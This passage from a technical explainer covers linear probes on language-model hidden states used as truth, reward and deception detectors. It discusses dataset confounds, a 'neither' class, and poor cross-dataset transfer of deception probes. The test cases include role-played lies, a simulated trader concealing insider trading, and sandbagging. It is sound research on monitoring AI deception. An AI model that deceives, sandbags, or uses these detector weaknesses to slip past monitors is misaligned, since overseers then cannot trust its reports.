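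The remedy is to match the proportions when building the dataset. Marks and Tegmark sampled the wrong countries for their false statements at the same frequencies as countries appeared in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. Bürger and colleagues took equal numbers of statements from each topic. They also showed why one topic isn't enough. After they removed t_G and t_P from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but its direction was useless on other topics. Each topic seems to have its own features that correlate with truth only within that topic.

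#### What response pairs do and don't remove

Anything the two responses in a pair share, including their topic, cancels when their scores are compared. The mass-mean direction from the programming example would rank 98% of pairs correctly, even though it was fitted on unmatched data.

Differences in length, style and formatting between the two responses don't cancel out, and they affect the mass-mean direction more when they correlate strongly with the label. Length can't contribute much in Kirin's preference pairs, because people chose the longer reply only slightly more than half the time. Length and formatting would contribute more in a dataset whose annotators preferred long, heavily formatted responses.

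Fitting on pairs can also remove the variation that the correction needs. This happens in the confound with k = 1 if length varies because some questions need longer answers, and the better response in each pair is longer by a constant amount. Taking differences removes the variation between prompts. The remaining variance is the same in every direction, so correcting for it leaves the mass-mean direction unchanged, and both probes rank 50% of target pairs correctly. A corrected probe fitted on single responses would rank 98% correctly, because length still varies among single responses with the same label.

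A developer who suspects such a confound can estimate the covariance from single responses. A more reliable solution is to choose source pairs in which the better response is longer about half the time. This works for both probes and has the same effect as training on statements and their negations.

### Responses that are neither true nor false

The means of two classes don't determine where a third kind of response will fall. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to mean-difference probes for this reason. Such a probe treats truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line, but some statements are neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names for cities, medicines and other things to make statements that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their mean-difference probe gave high truth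 scores to some of these statements.

One attempt to repair the probe applied conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find cut-offs that include the correct label 90% of the time. A score that doesn't clearly support either "true" or "false" is labelled "neither". But the formula in this attempt always treats a higher score as stronger support for "true", so only scores near the boundary can be labelled "neither". A statement about an invented city is therefore still labelled "true" if its score is very high.

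An alternative method, sAwMIL, trains three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither, and combines their outputs into three probabilities. It also searches all the tokens of a statement for the strongest signal instead of reading only the last one. The sAwMIL paper concludes from tests on 16 language models with 3 to 15 billion parameters that models represent "neither" separately and don't always represent truth and falsehood as opposites.

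The objection applies to any probe trained on two classes, including logistic regression. The mass-mean probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested also corrects for covariance, so their examples don't show a weakness specific to the plain mean difference.

Reward models have a third kind of response too, such as "I don't know", which developers may want to rank between a right answer and a wrong one. Here mass-mean has a problem of its own, even when the training data include the third kind. Suppose there are equal numbers of pairs comparing right with wrong, right with "I don't know", and "I don't know" with wrong. If the mean hidden states are μ_R, μ_W and μ_N, the three average differences add up to

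(μ_R − μ_W) + (μ_R − μ_N) + (μ_N − μ_W) = 2(μ_R − μ_W)

The mean for "I don't know" cancels out of the mass-mean direction, so the two-thirds of pairs that include that response contribute no information about where it should rank. Suppose the means are μ_R = (1, 0) for right answers, μ_W = (−1, 0) for wrong answers and μ_N = (1.5, 2) for "I don't know". The mass-mean direction is then (1, 0), which gives "I don't know" a score of 1.5 and the right answer a score of only 1.

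The direction (1, −0.5) gets the order right, with scores of 1, 0.5 and −1. Logistic regression can find a direction like this because it gives extra weight to the pairs it ranks wrongly. The corrected direction, computed from the same differences without noise, is (1, −0.75) and also gets the order right. A developer could fix mass-mean by including twice as many pairs of a right answer and "I don't know" as pairs of each other kind, which changes the direction to (1, −0.57).

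### Hallucination and deception detectors under shift

Choosing between the two probes won't help much if neither direction transfers to the new data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. Logistic regression's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and the alternatives, including a random forest and a small neural network, scored between 0.48 and 0.55. When logistic regression was trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, it scored between 0.45 and 0.56, though it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on.

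Deception detectors show larger drops. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted logistic-regression probes to four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset contained honest and deliberately false answers to factual questions, another contained role-play in which a character deceives, and the third contained answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. Within a dataset, AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. Between datasets it was:

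| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| False answers → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → false answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → false answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
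| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

The average is 0.52, about the same as guessing. Scores such as 0.147 are far below chance, so those probes must have relied on something that reverses between datasets. Flipping the sign would turn 0.147 into 0.853, but you would need target labels to know to do that.

Neither an arbitrary L2 penalty nor a poor choice of layer explains these failures. Kumar tuned the penalty by cross-validation, and for the two largest models, refitting the probes at the layer that worked best on the target made transfer slightly worse on average.

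A confound is a better explanation, at least for the false answers. The "deceptive" examples came from instructing the model to lie, but the model answered correctly in 29% to 41% of them. The probes separated these correct answers from the honest examples just as well as they separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both, so they had apparently learned to recognise the instruction. Every deceptive example had the instruction and no honest one did, so this confound doesn't vary within either class, and a mass-mean probe would presumably learn it too.

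More varied training data helped with changes of style. Probes fitted on ordinary text lost accuracy when the model wrote in styles such as pirate talk or slang, and for the 27B model they fell to chance. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested on four others. AUROC averaged 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. (An instruction to lie still distinguished the two classes, so these probes may also detect the instruction rather than the deception.)

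### Keeping only some principal components

Another possible remedy is to remove parts of the hidden state before fitting a probe. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested this with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The study fitted logistic-regression probes to role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other deception datasets. In one, a simulated trader reports whether it used inside information, and in another, it answers a direct question about this. The third covers sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose.

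The method has four steps:

1. Standardise the source hidden states and compute their first 100 principal components.
2. Give a language model the source examples that score highest and lowest on each component. Ask it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere.
3. Repeat the rating, and keep the components that get the top observed score, 6, both times. There were 19.
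4. Fit the probe on those components alone.

For comparison, Yoo and Skapars also chose components greedily, adding whichever most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. This shows how well a probe fitted on the source could do with a good choice of components, but the method can't be used when the target has no labels.

| Components | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
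| The 19 components rated most useful | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The ratings closed 78% of the gap for the trading report but only 25% for sandbagging. On the third dataset the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to improve. Keeping the components with the most variance did much worse than the greedy choice on the two harder targets. Keeping the components that contributed most to the source probe's scores was no better than using the whole hidden state. Transfer is therefore difficult partly because the strongest signals on the source data don't carry over to the targets.

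Yoo and Skapars didn't test mass-mean probes, but their results give some reason to doubt that one would have done better on the full hidden state. Without the covariance correction, a probe gives relatively more weight to the components with the most variance. The greedy selection for the trading report included components ranked as low as 97th by variance, whereas the nine that contributed most to the source probe were all among the first 12.

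Selecting components could change how the three directions compare, because the covariance of 19 numbers per response is much easier to estimate than that of 4,096. Logistic regression and the corrected direction would then lose much of their disadvantage from sampling error. Fitting all three directions on the same selected components would test this. The existing evidence comes from one language model and a source dataset with only 59 honest examples.
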